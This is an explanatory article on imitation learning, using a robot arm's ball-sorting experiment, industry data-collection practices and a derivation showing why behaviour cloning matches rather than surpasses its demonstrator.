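# Learning from Demonstrations: How Machines Copy Human Episodes, and Why They Rarely Surpass Them

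## What learning from demonstrations is and when to choose it

Learning from demonstrations trains a machine to do a task by having it copy recordings of people doing it. A person performs the task from start to finish many times while a computer records the situation and the person's action at each moment. A neural network then learns to predict the action from the situation. Engineers use the method for robot arms, self-driving cars, game-playing programs and language models. Researchers also call it imitation learning or apprenticeship learning, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) treats all these names as referring to one framework.

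A small experiment from autumn 2026 contains all the parts of learning from demonstrations. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, set out to train a robot arm costing a few hundred dollars to pick up a green felt ball, leave two red ones alone and drop the green one in a basket. One operator moved a second arm by hand, and the robot arm followed its movements. The operator did the task this way 225 times, at about 17 seconds each, while two cameras and the arm's joint sensors recorded 30 frames a second. Cowling then trained several kinds of network on up to 200 of the recordings. Each network takes the current camera images and the positions of the arm's six joints, and outputs the positions the joints should move to. Training adjusts the network until its outputs come close to what the operator did at the same point, and never scores it on whether the ball ends up in the basket.

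### The basic terms

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, represented as a sequence of observations and actions, $o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_H, a_H$. The number of steps, $H$, is the horizon. Cowling's recordings average 514 frames, so their $H$ is about 514. A demonstration is an episode that a person performs for a machine to learn from. The person is the demonstrator, and the machine is the learner.

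A policy, written $\pi(a \mid o)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $o$. People have policies too. When the ball is in a certain position, an operator might reach for it from the left two times in three and from the right otherwise. Those probabilities are the operator's policy for that position.

A reward $r_h$ is a number for how well step $h$ went. Adding the rewards over an episode gives its return, and the average return of a policy over many episodes is its expected return:

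$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\right]$$

The average covers everything random, such as the balls' starting positions. Suppose the reward is 1 at the end of the episode if the green ball is in the basket within 30 seconds, and 0 otherwise. Then $J$ is the probability of success. Cowling trained networks of one design on 100 demonstrations, and they succeeded in 37 of 40 test episodes, so their $J$ is roughly 0.93.

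The training data contain observations and actions but no rewards. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines the problem this way: given reward-free recordings of a demonstrator's policy $\pi^\star$, the learner has to find a policy $\hat\pi$ that makes the gap $J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi)$ small, without ever observing the rewards that $J$ adds up. The definition does not assume that the demonstrator is any good. The data record a clumsy grasp and a perfect one in the same way, as what the person did in that situation. Cowling's recordings open with a median of 2.8 seconds in which the operator has not yet moved, and the learner is trained to copy those frames just as it is trained to copy the grasp. An operator can throw away failed attempts, which adds a little information about success, but nothing marks one step of the remaining recordings as better than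 another.

### Other ways a person can teach

Demonstrating a task is demanding, and there are other ways to tell a machine what to do. They differ in the skill they require of the person and the information they give the learner.

| Way of teaching | What the person must be able to do | What the learner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Carry out the whole task through the machine's controls | An action for every situation in a complete episode |
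| Correction | Spot a mistake as the learner acts, and supply something better | Better actions, usually for a few steps, in situations the learner got itself into |
| Comparison | Tell which of two attempts is better | A preference between the two |
| Reward | Define success in a form a computer can calculate | A number for anything it tries |

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change that improves a stretch of behaviour, whereas a demonstration refers to no earlier attempt. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a demonstration often covers an entire episode, while a correction covers a small number of steps. Those few steps can be very useful because they address mistakes the learner actually makes. However, someone has to stand by while an unfinished policy acts, which Liu's course notes, *Imitation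 Learning*, warn may be unsafe or expensive where the policy can do damage. Developers often use both demonstrations and corrections. *DeMaVLA* (2026), a clothes-folding system from the appliance maker Midea and Tongji University, started with about 5,000 hours of demonstrations and then added human corrections of the robot's failures.

Comparing takes less skill again. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. An answer took three to five seconds. From the answers they fitted a reward function, on the assumption that the chance of a person preferring clip 1 depends on the total predicted reward $\hat R$ of each clip:

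$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}}$$

Equal totals give an even chance, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The learner then practises to raise the predicted reward through reinforcement learning, trying actions and making those that lead to more reward more likely. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a backflip in simulation, which people can recognise at a glance but would struggle to produce joint by joint. But the comparisons covered less than 1% of what the learner did. The rest was trial and error with nobody watching, which is easy to run in a simulator but may not be elsewhere. Comparisons also need behaviour to compare, and demonstrations can provide a starting point. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) uses demonstrations collected before training and comparisons collected during it.

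If someone can write the reward by hand, training no longer needs a person in the loop. *ALOE* (2026) includes an attempt to do this for folding T-shirts, with penalties that cover specific failures but don't describe a well-folded shirt. The robot is penalized if its gripper closes on nothing or on several layers of cloth, or if it keeps shaking the garment, starts to fold before flattening, flattens again halfway through, hits the table, or runs past 10,000 steps.

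### Copying the behaviour or inferring the goal

A machine can learn either a policy or a reward function from demonstrations. Behaviour cloning treats the recordings as a prediction problem and looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function the demonstrator seems to be pursuing, then uses reinforcement learning to pursue it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the first approach as asking "how" the demonstrator solves the task and the second as asking "why" the demonstrator acts that way.

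The difference matters when circumstances change. If the basket is moved to a shelf that appears in none of the recordings, a cloned policy has no example to follow, but a learner that has correctly inferred that the ball belongs in the basket can search for a new route. In this sense, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

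Behaviour alone does not determine the goal, because a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) identifies this as a key issue. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. Less trivially, an operator who never touches the red balls may be avoiding them on purpose or may have no use for them, and the recordings look the same either way. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most sharply separates the demonstrator's policy from worse ones. Pieter Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) narrowed the choice by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features known in advance. Behaviour cloning avoids this problem because it copies actions without inferring a goal, and it needs no practice runs. Foster and colleagues describe it as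 the most widely used way to learn from a fixed set of recordings.

### From a van to language models

Accounts of the method usually begin with ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, trained the first version on simulated road images rather than a person's driving. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes a later network, with 960 input pixels and five hidden units, that learned from about five minutes of a person's driving, with some artificial variation to teach it to recover from drifting. It then drove at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed. Work on inferring rewards followed in the early 2000s. From about 2016 researchers cloned behaviour with much larger networks, for cars, robot arms and video games. Language models belong to the same family because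 they learn to predict the next word of text that people wrote. Developers then usually train them on example responses, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. Robot datasets have since grown too. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the company Physical Intelligence trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. By December 2026 the American startup Sunday had put a laundry-folding robot into 20 homes, according to *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026).

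### Choosing the method

Four questions decide most cases.

- Can a person do the task through the machine's own controls? Someone who folds shirts beautifully by hand may fold them badly with a pair of remote grippers, and it is the bad folding that ends up in the data. For some machines there is no usable demonstration at all. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) cites the mismatch between human and machine bodies, and Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape.
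- Is success hard to write as a reward? Demonstrations are most useful where showing is easier than specifying, as with grasping an object. If a short program can check the result, reinforcement learning can aim at the result directly.
- Is trial and error dangerous or slow? Reinforcement learning may need thousands or millions of steps of practice. Behaviour cloning needs none during training, although the finished policy still has to have its first run somewhere.
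- Is matching the person enough? Cloning aims at the demonstrator's level and, with some exceptions, gets no further.

Demonstrations of a task are not an option if the answer to the question about controls is "no", and they are useful only as a first stage if the answer to the question about matching is "no". The other two questions are about how good the alternative is.

Learning from demonstrations suits folding laundry at home well. People can demonstrate folds with remote-controlled grippers or a sensor glove. The glove Sunday's volunteers wear costs about $200 to make and nearly matches the robot's hand in structure, according to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026). People can easily see whether a fold is good, but a score for it is awkward to compute. For Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), human annotators graded every attempt and took off a star if, for instance, edges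 that should meet were more than two inches apart. Trial and error would be slow rather than dangerous, since at the robot's median time of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment, a thousand practice folds would take about 37 hours. Copying people is also good enough for this task, because few households need a robot that folds better than they do.

Sunday's results fit that assessment. The company counted 99.1% of 785 attempts as successes, and in the 20 homes the robot handled 1,860 garments without remote control for 99.8% of the working time. The second figure measures the robot's independence, not the tidiness of its work. The figures also don't show what copying achieves alone, since IT之家 describes a second stage of training in which the robot practises and corrects its own errors. Matching a person is harder in an industrial laundry, where slow work costs money. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots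 are finally folding towels*, reports on a French robot with a claimed success rate of 99.5% over an 18-hour shift, at 68% of a human worker's output. An operator who wants a robot to work faster than people can steer it has to add something to the demonstrations. Amin and colleagues added human corrections and scores for the outcome of each attempt, and more than doubled output on some of their hardest tasks.

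Medical questions also suit demonstrations, at least at first. A doctor can type exactly the kind of reply the model should produce. A program can check an exam answer against a key, but there is no key for a reply to a worried patient, which should be correct, say what is uncertain, and send the patient to hospital when, and only when, they need to go. Testing replies on patients would be dangerous, and the outcome might take months to appear. A model that answered as well as a careful specialist would already be useful to most people who ask. The main obstacle is doctors' time. Judging two draft answers usually takes less time than writing one, which is a reason to start with written examples and continue with comparisons.

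Learning from demonstrations alone is a poor way to prove a theorem that nobody has proved, because no one can demonstrate the proof and a learner that only matches what people have done so far will fail. Success, however, is unusually easy to write as a reward. Once someone has stated the theorem in a formal language, a proof-checking program can accept or reject any attempt, and a rejected attempt hurts nobody. The task therefore suits reinforcement learning or some other kind of search. Proofs of other theorems are still valuable as demonstrations at the start, because a learner that has never seen a proof will almost never find one that the checker accepts, and it can't learn from the scores if every attempt scores zero.

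## Recording, training and testing: a robot arm example

Cowling's experiment with the green ball followed the same steps as much larger projects: recording demonstrations, cleaning the data, training a policy, running it and scoring it. The task was small, and each attempt either succeeded or failed, but Cowling kept the video and joint movements from all 1,340 test episodes. This makes it possible to see where each policy went wrong and judge how far to trust its success rate.

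### Recording

Cowling's operator controlled the robot arm by hand from a distance (teleoperation). The operator recorded nine batches of 25 demonstrations, each under slightly different lighting, and a random number generator determined where the balls went. The 225 demonstrations total a little over an hour of movement.

According to Potter (2026) in *How to Train Your Robot*, the main benefit of teleoperation is that the data closely match what the robot can do, because they come from the robot itself. The main drawback is cost, since every hour of data takes a robot and a person to steer it. Operators also often can't feel what the gripper is touching, which makes delicate work hard to demonstrate. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

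Teleoperation has become a job. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (June 2026) describes Fernando Flores, who works for the San Francisco startup Encord and can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. He moves the mug and rearranges the counter between attempts. Encord charges clients up to $1,000 for an hour of data. Another company, Tutor Intelligence, keeps 100 robots in Massachusetts and has people in Mexico, the Philippines and Boston control them.

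China had opened more than 70 robot training centres by the end of June 2026 and had over 40 more planned or under construction, according to People's Daily's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026). One reason to build so many is that companies have trouble sharing data because, as MERICS's *Embodied AI* points out, neither the robots nor their software follow common standards. Xinhua's *In pics* (2026) reports that a centre in Cixi with 40 robots can produce over 30,000 hours of data a year. That is 750 hours per robot, or about three hours per working day.

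Totals from different centres are hard to compare. In Wuhan, 40 trainers produce more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day, according to People's Daily's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026). That is more than 500 per trainer, or about one a minute over an eight-hour shift. But at a centre in Liuzhou that Reuters visited for *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), an experienced trainer might get one usable movement in 50 attempts, and a novice one in 300. At the experienced trainer's rate, 500 usable movements would take 25,000 attempts a day, so either the tasks differ enormously or the centres define "usable" differently.

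Some companies avoid the cost of the robot by recording people's hands. *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data*, in The Standard, describes workers who wear sensors while they tighten screws, pick fruit or fold clothes, for about 20 yuan (under $3) an hour. This makes it cheap to record in many real homes and shops, although someone still has to translate the movements into ones a robot can make.

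### Repeating the task or changing the scene

Most of the evidence favours recording demonstrations in new places over recording more in the same place. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) reports that Fanqi Lin and colleagues gathered over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and tested the resulting policies in more than 15,000 real attempts. Performance in unfamiliar settings kept improving as they added environments and objects, but more demonstrations of the same object in the same environment stopped helping at about 50. With 32 environments, one object in each and 50 demonstrations per object, the policy succeeded about 90% of the time with new objects in new places. According to *Physical AI* (2026), four people could record enough demonstrations for two tasks in an afternoon.

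The quantity and variety of demonstrations usually grow together, so the most informative experiments hold the quantity fixed. The developers of $\pi_{0.5}$, one of the models Cowling tested, spread a fixed number of training samples over 3 to 104 locations. *HubEgo-100K* reports that performance in unseen homes generally improved with the number of locations, and that the policy trained on 104 locations did nearly as well as one trained in the test homes themselves. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) found the same pattern in simulation, where 1,000 demonstrations gave better results in 100 unseen scenes when they came from more simulated worlds.

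Variety can also reduce how much repetition a learner needs. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) trained robots to throw away rubbish and fetch drinks. On the rubbish task, halving the number of demonstrations clearly hurt a policy trained on four target objects but made almost no difference to one trained on 16.

*MolmoB0T* (2026) is an exception. It found that adding environments had little effect when the number of simulated demonstrations was held at 50,000, but that raising the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000 helped. The benefit of more demonstrations fits with Lin's results, because 50,000 demonstrations across 5,000 environments is only ten in each, far below the level at which more repetitions stopped helping in Lin's study. Adding environments may have had little effect because several rooms counted as one environment, so each already contained a good deal of variety.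 *Physical AI* concludes that variety matters more than volume but warns that controlled studies are rare.

Cowling's demonstrations are at the repetitive end of this range. They all show one task on one table, and the study tested the arm only at positions inside the area they covered. The study measures how much practice material a single setting needs. It did not test the arm with a different ball or table.

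### Cleaning

Operators usually begin by deleting failed attempts, as Flores does when he spills coffee. China Daily (2026) quotes the opposite view, that a dropped cup is vital data because a robot must also learn what is wrong. Whether failures are worth keeping depends on the training method. Behaviour cloning would imitate the drop like any other action, but a failed attempt is useful to methods that also record how the attempt turned out.

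Successful demonstrations can also cause problems, as the idle seconds at the start of Cowling's recordings did. Cowling first trained policies on those recordings with a network design called Diffusion Policy, and the arm failed to start moving in 106 of 110 test episodes. The motors were working, but the policy's commands kept the arm in place. Cowling then cut the idle opening from every demonstration, which removed 17.4% of all frames, and trained the same design again. With the new policies, the arm failed to start in 15 of 150 episodes, nine of them with policies trained on just 12 demonstrations.

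The frozen arm was copying its demonstrator faithfully. At 30 frames a second, 2.8 seconds is 84 frames in which the arm is in its starting position and the operator keeps it there. The operator then moves on a frame that looks the same, and neither the cameras nor the joint sensors recorded what prompted the move. For a policy that sees only the latest frame or two, the correct action is therefore "stay" in roughly 84 of every 85 examples of this situation.

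A policy that reproduced those odds exactly would have a 1 in 85 chance of leaving at each frame, and on average would wait about as long as the operator did. But a policy that picks the most common action stays put. At the next frame it faces the same situation and stays again, until the time runs out. It never touches the ball, even though it predicts the operator's action correctly on almost every idle frame.

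Other conditions affected how often the arm froze. Cowling ran the tests at about half the brightness of the recordings. When the room was brighter, untrimmed Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 episodes instead of 2. Two models that Cowling retrained on the untrimmed recordings, with a setting that averages the network's weights over time, started in 12 of 20. Idle frames therefore don't always freeze a policy. Still, an untrimmed control model tested alongside the trimmed ones failed to start in 9 of 10 episodes, so a change in the equipment doesn't explain the improvement after trimming. Trimming also takes little effort, and an operator can avoid the idle frames by starting the recording with the arm already moving.

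### Training

Cowling compared four network designs. All of them predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the robot carries out before the policy processes a new observation. Chunks help limit how much small errors grow over an episode.

- ACT, short for Action Chunking with Transformers, is a small network that learns the task without any earlier robot data. It predicts 100 steps at once, or 3.3 seconds of movement.
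- Diffusion Policy also starts without robot data. It begins with random numbers and refines them in repeated steps until they form a plausible movement, so it can produce different movements in the same situation.
- SmolVLA joins a compact model already trained on images and text to an "action expert", a smaller network that produces the movements. Its developers pretrained it on robot recordings that members of an open-source community had collected, and it takes a written instruction as well as camera images.
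- $\pi_{0.5}$, from Physical Intelligence, has the same two-part structure but is much larger, with 4.1 billion weights. The company pretrained it on a much larger collection of data from many robots.

Each training step adjusts the network using a small batch of moments from the demonstrations. Training ACT took 100,000 steps, with eight moments in each, and lasted 4.6 hours on one rented graphics processor.

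Cowling trained each design on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, with each larger set including all the demonstrations in the smaller ones. Cowling also trained several versions at each size with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples but not the demonstrations. The table gives the number of successes out of the total test episodes for Diffusion Policy trained on the trimmed recordings.

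| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
| SmolVLA | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |

Pretraining helped a lot when demonstrations were scarce. With 12 demonstrations, the pretrained $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 40% of episodes, while ACT almost never succeeded. With 100, ACT matched $\pi_{0.5}$ and may have done better. ACT also improved sharply between 50 and 100 demonstrations in a single setting, so the limit of about 50 that Lin's group found does not hold for every task and policy.

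It is tempting to read the table as showing that $\pi_{0.5}$ has nothing more to learn after 25 demonstrations. But Cowling used the same number of training steps for every set size, so a larger set meant fewer looks at each frame. The number of passes through the data is

$$\text{passes} = \frac{\text{training steps} \times \text{examples per step}}{\text{frames in the training set}}$$

With 200 demonstrations, ACT made $100{,}000 \times 8 / 102{,}792$, or about 7.8, passes through the data, compared with 130 for the set of 12. For $\pi_{0.5}$ the number of passes fell from 31 to 1.9. Its success rate might have levelled off because more data didn't help, or because training stopped too early. Published training runs for $\pi_{0.5}$ take 20,000 to 30,000 steps or more, and Cowling's took 6,000. Cowling therefore doesn't claim that either ACT or $\pi_{0.5}$ had reached its ceiling, and plans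 to repeat the experiment with the number of passes held constant.

The training settings could matter more than the data. The results for $\pi_{0.5}$ in the table come from training the whole action expert. Cowling had first tried low-rank adaptation, which reduces computing needs by training only a small set of added weights, in this case 0.07% of the model. This method succeeded in 4 of 110 episodes, compared with 130 of 200 for training the whole action expert. Someone who had tried only low-rank adaptation might have blamed the model or the demonstrations. But when Cowling raised the learning rate for the added weights tenfold in a small trial, one model went from 0 successes in 10 to 5 in 10.

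SmolVLA's success rate drops after 50 demonstrations for a different reason. Cowling trained it on the untrimmed recordings, and it never started in 94 of 200 episodes. Its success rate peaks at 50 demonstrations because it froze least often there. When it did start, it succeeded in 66% of episodes with 50 demonstrations, 61% with 100 and 71% with 200.

Chunk length might explain why some policies froze and others did not. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict chunks of 48 and 50 steps, about 1.6 seconds, and at the start of a typical demonstration the arm stays still for the whole chunk. Most of ACT's longer chunks include the moment when the operator begins to move, and ACT started every time. But $\pi_{0.5}$ also predicts 50 steps and never froze, so chunk length can't be the whole explanation.

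### Running and scoring

Cowling tested every policy on the same ten arrangements of the balls, with 30 seconds for each. Only a delivered ball counted as a success, so an episode that ended with the ball still in the gripper was a failure.

A success rate alone doesn't show what needs fixing, so Cowling used the recordings to determine how far each episode got through four stages. The arm started if a joint moved at least 60 degrees. It reached the ball if the ball was between the gripper's jaws when they closed, and carried it if the ball stayed there for at least two seconds. The last stage was delivering the ball to the basket. The next table gives the share of episodes that reached each stage. It combines all the training set sizes and includes some extra arrangements that Cowling tested only with ACT.

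| Policy (number of episodes) | Arm started | Gripper reached ball | Ball carried | Ball delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT (300) | 100% | 69% | 52% | 50% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ (200) | 100% | 89% | 68% | 65% |
| SmolVLA (200) | 53% | 38% | 29% | 28% |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed (150) | 90% | 53% | 37% | 33% |

Once a policy was carrying the ball, it nearly always delivered it. The policies differed mainly in whether they started and whether the gripper reached the right place. ACT's problems changed as its training set grew. With 12 demonstrations, it usually closed the gripper on empty space. With 25 or 50, it often reached the ball and then lost it. With 100, it reached the ball in 59 of 60 episodes and rarely dropped it.

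The ladder can show differences between policies with similar scores. With 50 demonstrations, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 27 of 40 episodes and SmolVLA in 21. But SmolVLA failed to start in eight episodes, while $\pi_{0.5}$ always started and most of its failures happened during grasping. Trimming the demonstrations might therefore help SmolVLA but would not improve the grasp of $\pi_{0.5}$.

### How much the scores can vary

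Forty episodes give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If a policy's true success rate is $p$ and the episodes are independent, the margin of error for $n$ episodes is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a policy that succeeds half the time, 40 episodes give a margin of about 15 percentage points either way. Cowling used a related formula that works better near 0% and 100%. For ACT, which succeeded in 37 of 40 episodes, it gives a success rate between 80% and 97%. A comparison of two policies with 40 episodes each can't reliably detect a difference smaller than about 25 points, so ACT's 18-point lead over $\pi_{0.5}$ at 100 demonstrations is too small to be reliable. Halving the margin would take four times as many episodes.

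Scores from ten-episode tests can vary widely even when the network stays the same. Cowling ran 12 pairs of these tests, using the same saved network, or checkpoint, and the same arrangements for both tests in a pair. The two scores differed by an average of two successes out of ten. One Diffusion Policy checkpoint scored 7 and then, six days later, 2. Across all the pairs, 40 of 120 arrangements changed from success to failure or the reverse, close to the 44 expected by chance. Two policies tested ten times each would have to differ by about six successes before chance became an unlikely explanation.

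Results also vary between training runs. With 100 demonstrations, one Diffusion Policy seed scored 6 out of 10, while another scored 0 both times Cowling tested it. Testing a single checkpoint more times would not have revealed this, so anyone comparing training methods needs several training runs and enough tests of each.

The scoring can be wrong too. The person who recorded Cowling's demonstrations also scored the tests, and knew which policy was running. Cowling later checked the score sheet against the recordings and corrected 27 of the 1,340 entries, or 2%. Sixteen recorded successes were really failures, including four in which the arm had never moved, and six recorded failures were really successes. Ten of the 27 errors came from results entered in the wrong row. The corrections lowered the total only from 473 successes to 463, but such errors could matter in a comparison based on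 ten episodes.

### Comparing the policy with the person

These results don't show whether the policy was as good as its demonstrator, because Cowling doesn't report how often the operator succeeded. That rate can't be calculated from the demonstrations unless someone also counted the attempts the operator discarded. A fair comparison would have the operator control the arm again with the same ten arrangements, lighting and 30-second limit, and score those episodes the same way as the policy's.

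The controls matter because people can be much worse at a task when they work through a robot than when they use their own hands. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, built an assistant that makes small corrections to an operator's movements. In their user study, it raised the success rate for threading a nut from 40% to 100% and cut the average time for inserting a peg from 26.0 to 18.1 seconds. A policy that threaded the nut 70% of the time would do better than the unassisted operators and worse than the assisted ones, but we still wouldn't know how it compared with a person threading the nut by hand.

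Better controls also gave the learner better examples. Sha and colleagues trained one policy on 34 successful demonstrations recorded without assistance and another on 34 recorded with it, then tested both from the same 20 starting positions. The policy trained on unassisted demonstrations grasped the object 6 times and never inserted it. The other policy grasped it 19 times and inserted it 9 times. Using only successful demonstrations had therefore not made the two sets equally useful.

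The time limit also affects the comparison. ACT's successful episodes lasted a median of 16.5 seconds, close to the demonstrations' average of 17, but SmolVLA's lasted 22 seconds because it often started late. A 20-second limit would penalize SmolVLA for starting late, while a one-minute limit might give both people and policies time to recover from a missed grasp.

Even with all of this matched, 40 episodes each might be too few to show which is better. Suppose the operator succeeded in all 40 and ACT in 37. If the two were equally good and the three failures fell at random among the 80 episodes, one of them would have all three failures about one time in four.

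## Why training on demonstrations copies the demonstrator instead of improving on them

With unlimited demonstrations and a network flexible enough to fit them, behaviour cloning produces a policy that performs exactly as well as its demonstrator on average. This holds for any task and any definition of success, because the training loss includes no measure of success.

### The objective and its minimum

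Behaviour cloning usually minimises the logarithmic loss, or log loss. Given $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each, it looks for the policy

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log\frac{1}{\pi(a_h^i \mid o_h^i)}$$

Each term in the sum is small if the policy gives a high probability to the action the demonstrator took, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Foster and colleagues point out that minimising the sum means finding the policy that makes the recorded episodes most probable.

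Imagine a courier who can take two routes to the same address. Route A gets the parcel there on time in 90% of trips, and route B in 20%. The courier takes A 70% of the time and B 30%, so the overall success rate is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$. A learner that copies the courier has one number to choose, the probability $q$ of taking route A. Its average loss is

$$L(q) = 0.7\log\frac{1}{q} + 0.3\log\frac{1}{1-q}$$

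The slope of this curve, $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, is zero at $q = 0.7$, so the loss is lowest when the learner takes A exactly as often as the courier does.

| How often the policy takes route A | Average log loss | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.55 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.83 |
| 99% | 1.389 | 0.89 |

A policy that took A 90% of the time would deliver many more parcels on time, but its loss would be higher, so training would move it back to 70%.

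The same thing happens with any number of actions. In a situation $o$, the average loss splits into two parts:

$$\sum_a \pi^\star(a \mid o)\log\frac{1}{\pi(a \mid o)} = \sum_a \pi^\star(a \mid o)\log\frac{1}{\pi^\star(a \mid o)} + \sum_a \pi^\star(a \mid o)\log\frac{\pi^\star(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}$$

The first sum on the right depends only on the demonstrator's policy $\pi^\star$, so training can't change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if the two policies give every action the same probability. The learned policy therefore minimises the objective when it matches $\pi^\star$ in every situation the demonstrations cover, and the objective doesn't determine what it does in other situations.

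If the demonstrator's and the copy's policies match in every situation, every episode is equally likely under both. The probability of an episode is the probability of its starting situation, multiplied by the policy's probability for each action and the world's probability for each response. The probabilities of the starting situation and the responses are the same for the demonstrator and the copy, so $J(\hat\pi) = J(\pi^\star)$ whatever the reward is. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a car that follows the one in front, where the reward is the outcome multiplied by an unknown number $\alpha$. The demonstrator and the copy both score $0.9\alpha$, so if $\alpha$ were negative, the copy would reproduce the demonstrator's bad score. The proof assumes that nothing hidden from the learner influenced both the demonstrator's actions and the outcome.

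Foster and colleagues proved how fast a copy approaches this limit when the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, their bound on the gap in expected return shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, so doubling the demonstrations halves the bound. If the demonstrator varies, the main part of the bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. Variation is harder to learn because the recorded proportions can differ by chance from the demonstrator's true ones. In 100 recorded trips, the courier could easily take route A anywhere from 65 to 75 times. A learner that matched those proportions exactly would succeed between 65.5% and 72.5% of the time, so chance could put it slightly above or below the courier.

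### The missing weight

Training changes the network's weights $\theta$ in small steps. In behaviour cloning and in the basic form of reinforcement learning, the average step goes in these directions:

$$\text{Behaviour cloning:} \quad \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^\star}\left[\,1 \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\right]$$

$$\text{Reinforcement learning:} \quad \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\,r \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\right]$$

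The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the change to the parameters $\theta$ that makes action $a$ more probable. Reinforcement learning applies this change to the learner's own actions, weighting each by the reward $r$ that followed. Behaviour cloning applies it to the demonstrator's actions, each with a weight of 1. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes this as giving every part of a demonstrated answer "uniform, positive credit".

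Suppose the courier's copy stores a single score for route A and converts it into the probability of taking that route. Each recorded trip pushes the score towards the route taken by 1 minus the probability the copy already gives that route. When the copy takes A 70% of the time, each trip along A pushes the score by 0.3 and each trip along B pushes it by 0.7. Because the courier also took A on 70% of the recorded trips, the average pushes are $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ towards A and $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$ towards B, so they cancel and the score stops changing on average.

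Reinforcement learning multiplies each push by the reward. The average push towards A becomes $0.21 \times 0.9 = 0.189$, and the average push towards B becomes $0.21 \times 0.2 = 0.042$. The policy shifts towards A until it almost never takes B and its success rate is close to 0.90.

Without the reward, training gives the demonstrator's worst actions the same weight as the best ones. A bad action can even change the network more in a single training step, because the update is larger for an action to which the network assigned a low probability.

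*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model to imitate demonstrations, is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an unusual reward. The reward is 1 if the model's answer is identical to the demonstration and 0 otherwise, divided by the probability the model gave that answer. A correct proof that differs from the demonstration by a single word therefore gets a reward of 0. *GFT* (2026) derives the same formula and calls it a "degenerate" form of reinforcement learning.

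Wu and colleagues blamed the division for unstable training, since it makes the step very large when the demonstrated answer is improbable. They cancelled the division by multiplying the loss on each word or word fragment by the probability the model gave that word or fragment. On five mathematics tests, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average score of a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 15.9% to 18.0%, while the modified version raised it to 31.6%. The modified version has no information about which demonstrations are good, but it has a different optimum. With the courier's data, it would move all the probability to the more common route. That would help here because the courier usually takes the better route, but it would hurt if the courier usually took B.

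### Why the learner doesn't find anything new

Suppose a route C always gets the parcel there on time, but the courier has never taken it. The recordings contain no trip along C, so they give no information about where it leads. A copy that moved 10% of its trips to C would raise its success rate from 0.69 to 0.72. But it would also have less probability left for A and B, which would raise its loss by $\log(1/0.9)$, or about 0.105, so the loss is lowest when C has a probability of zero.

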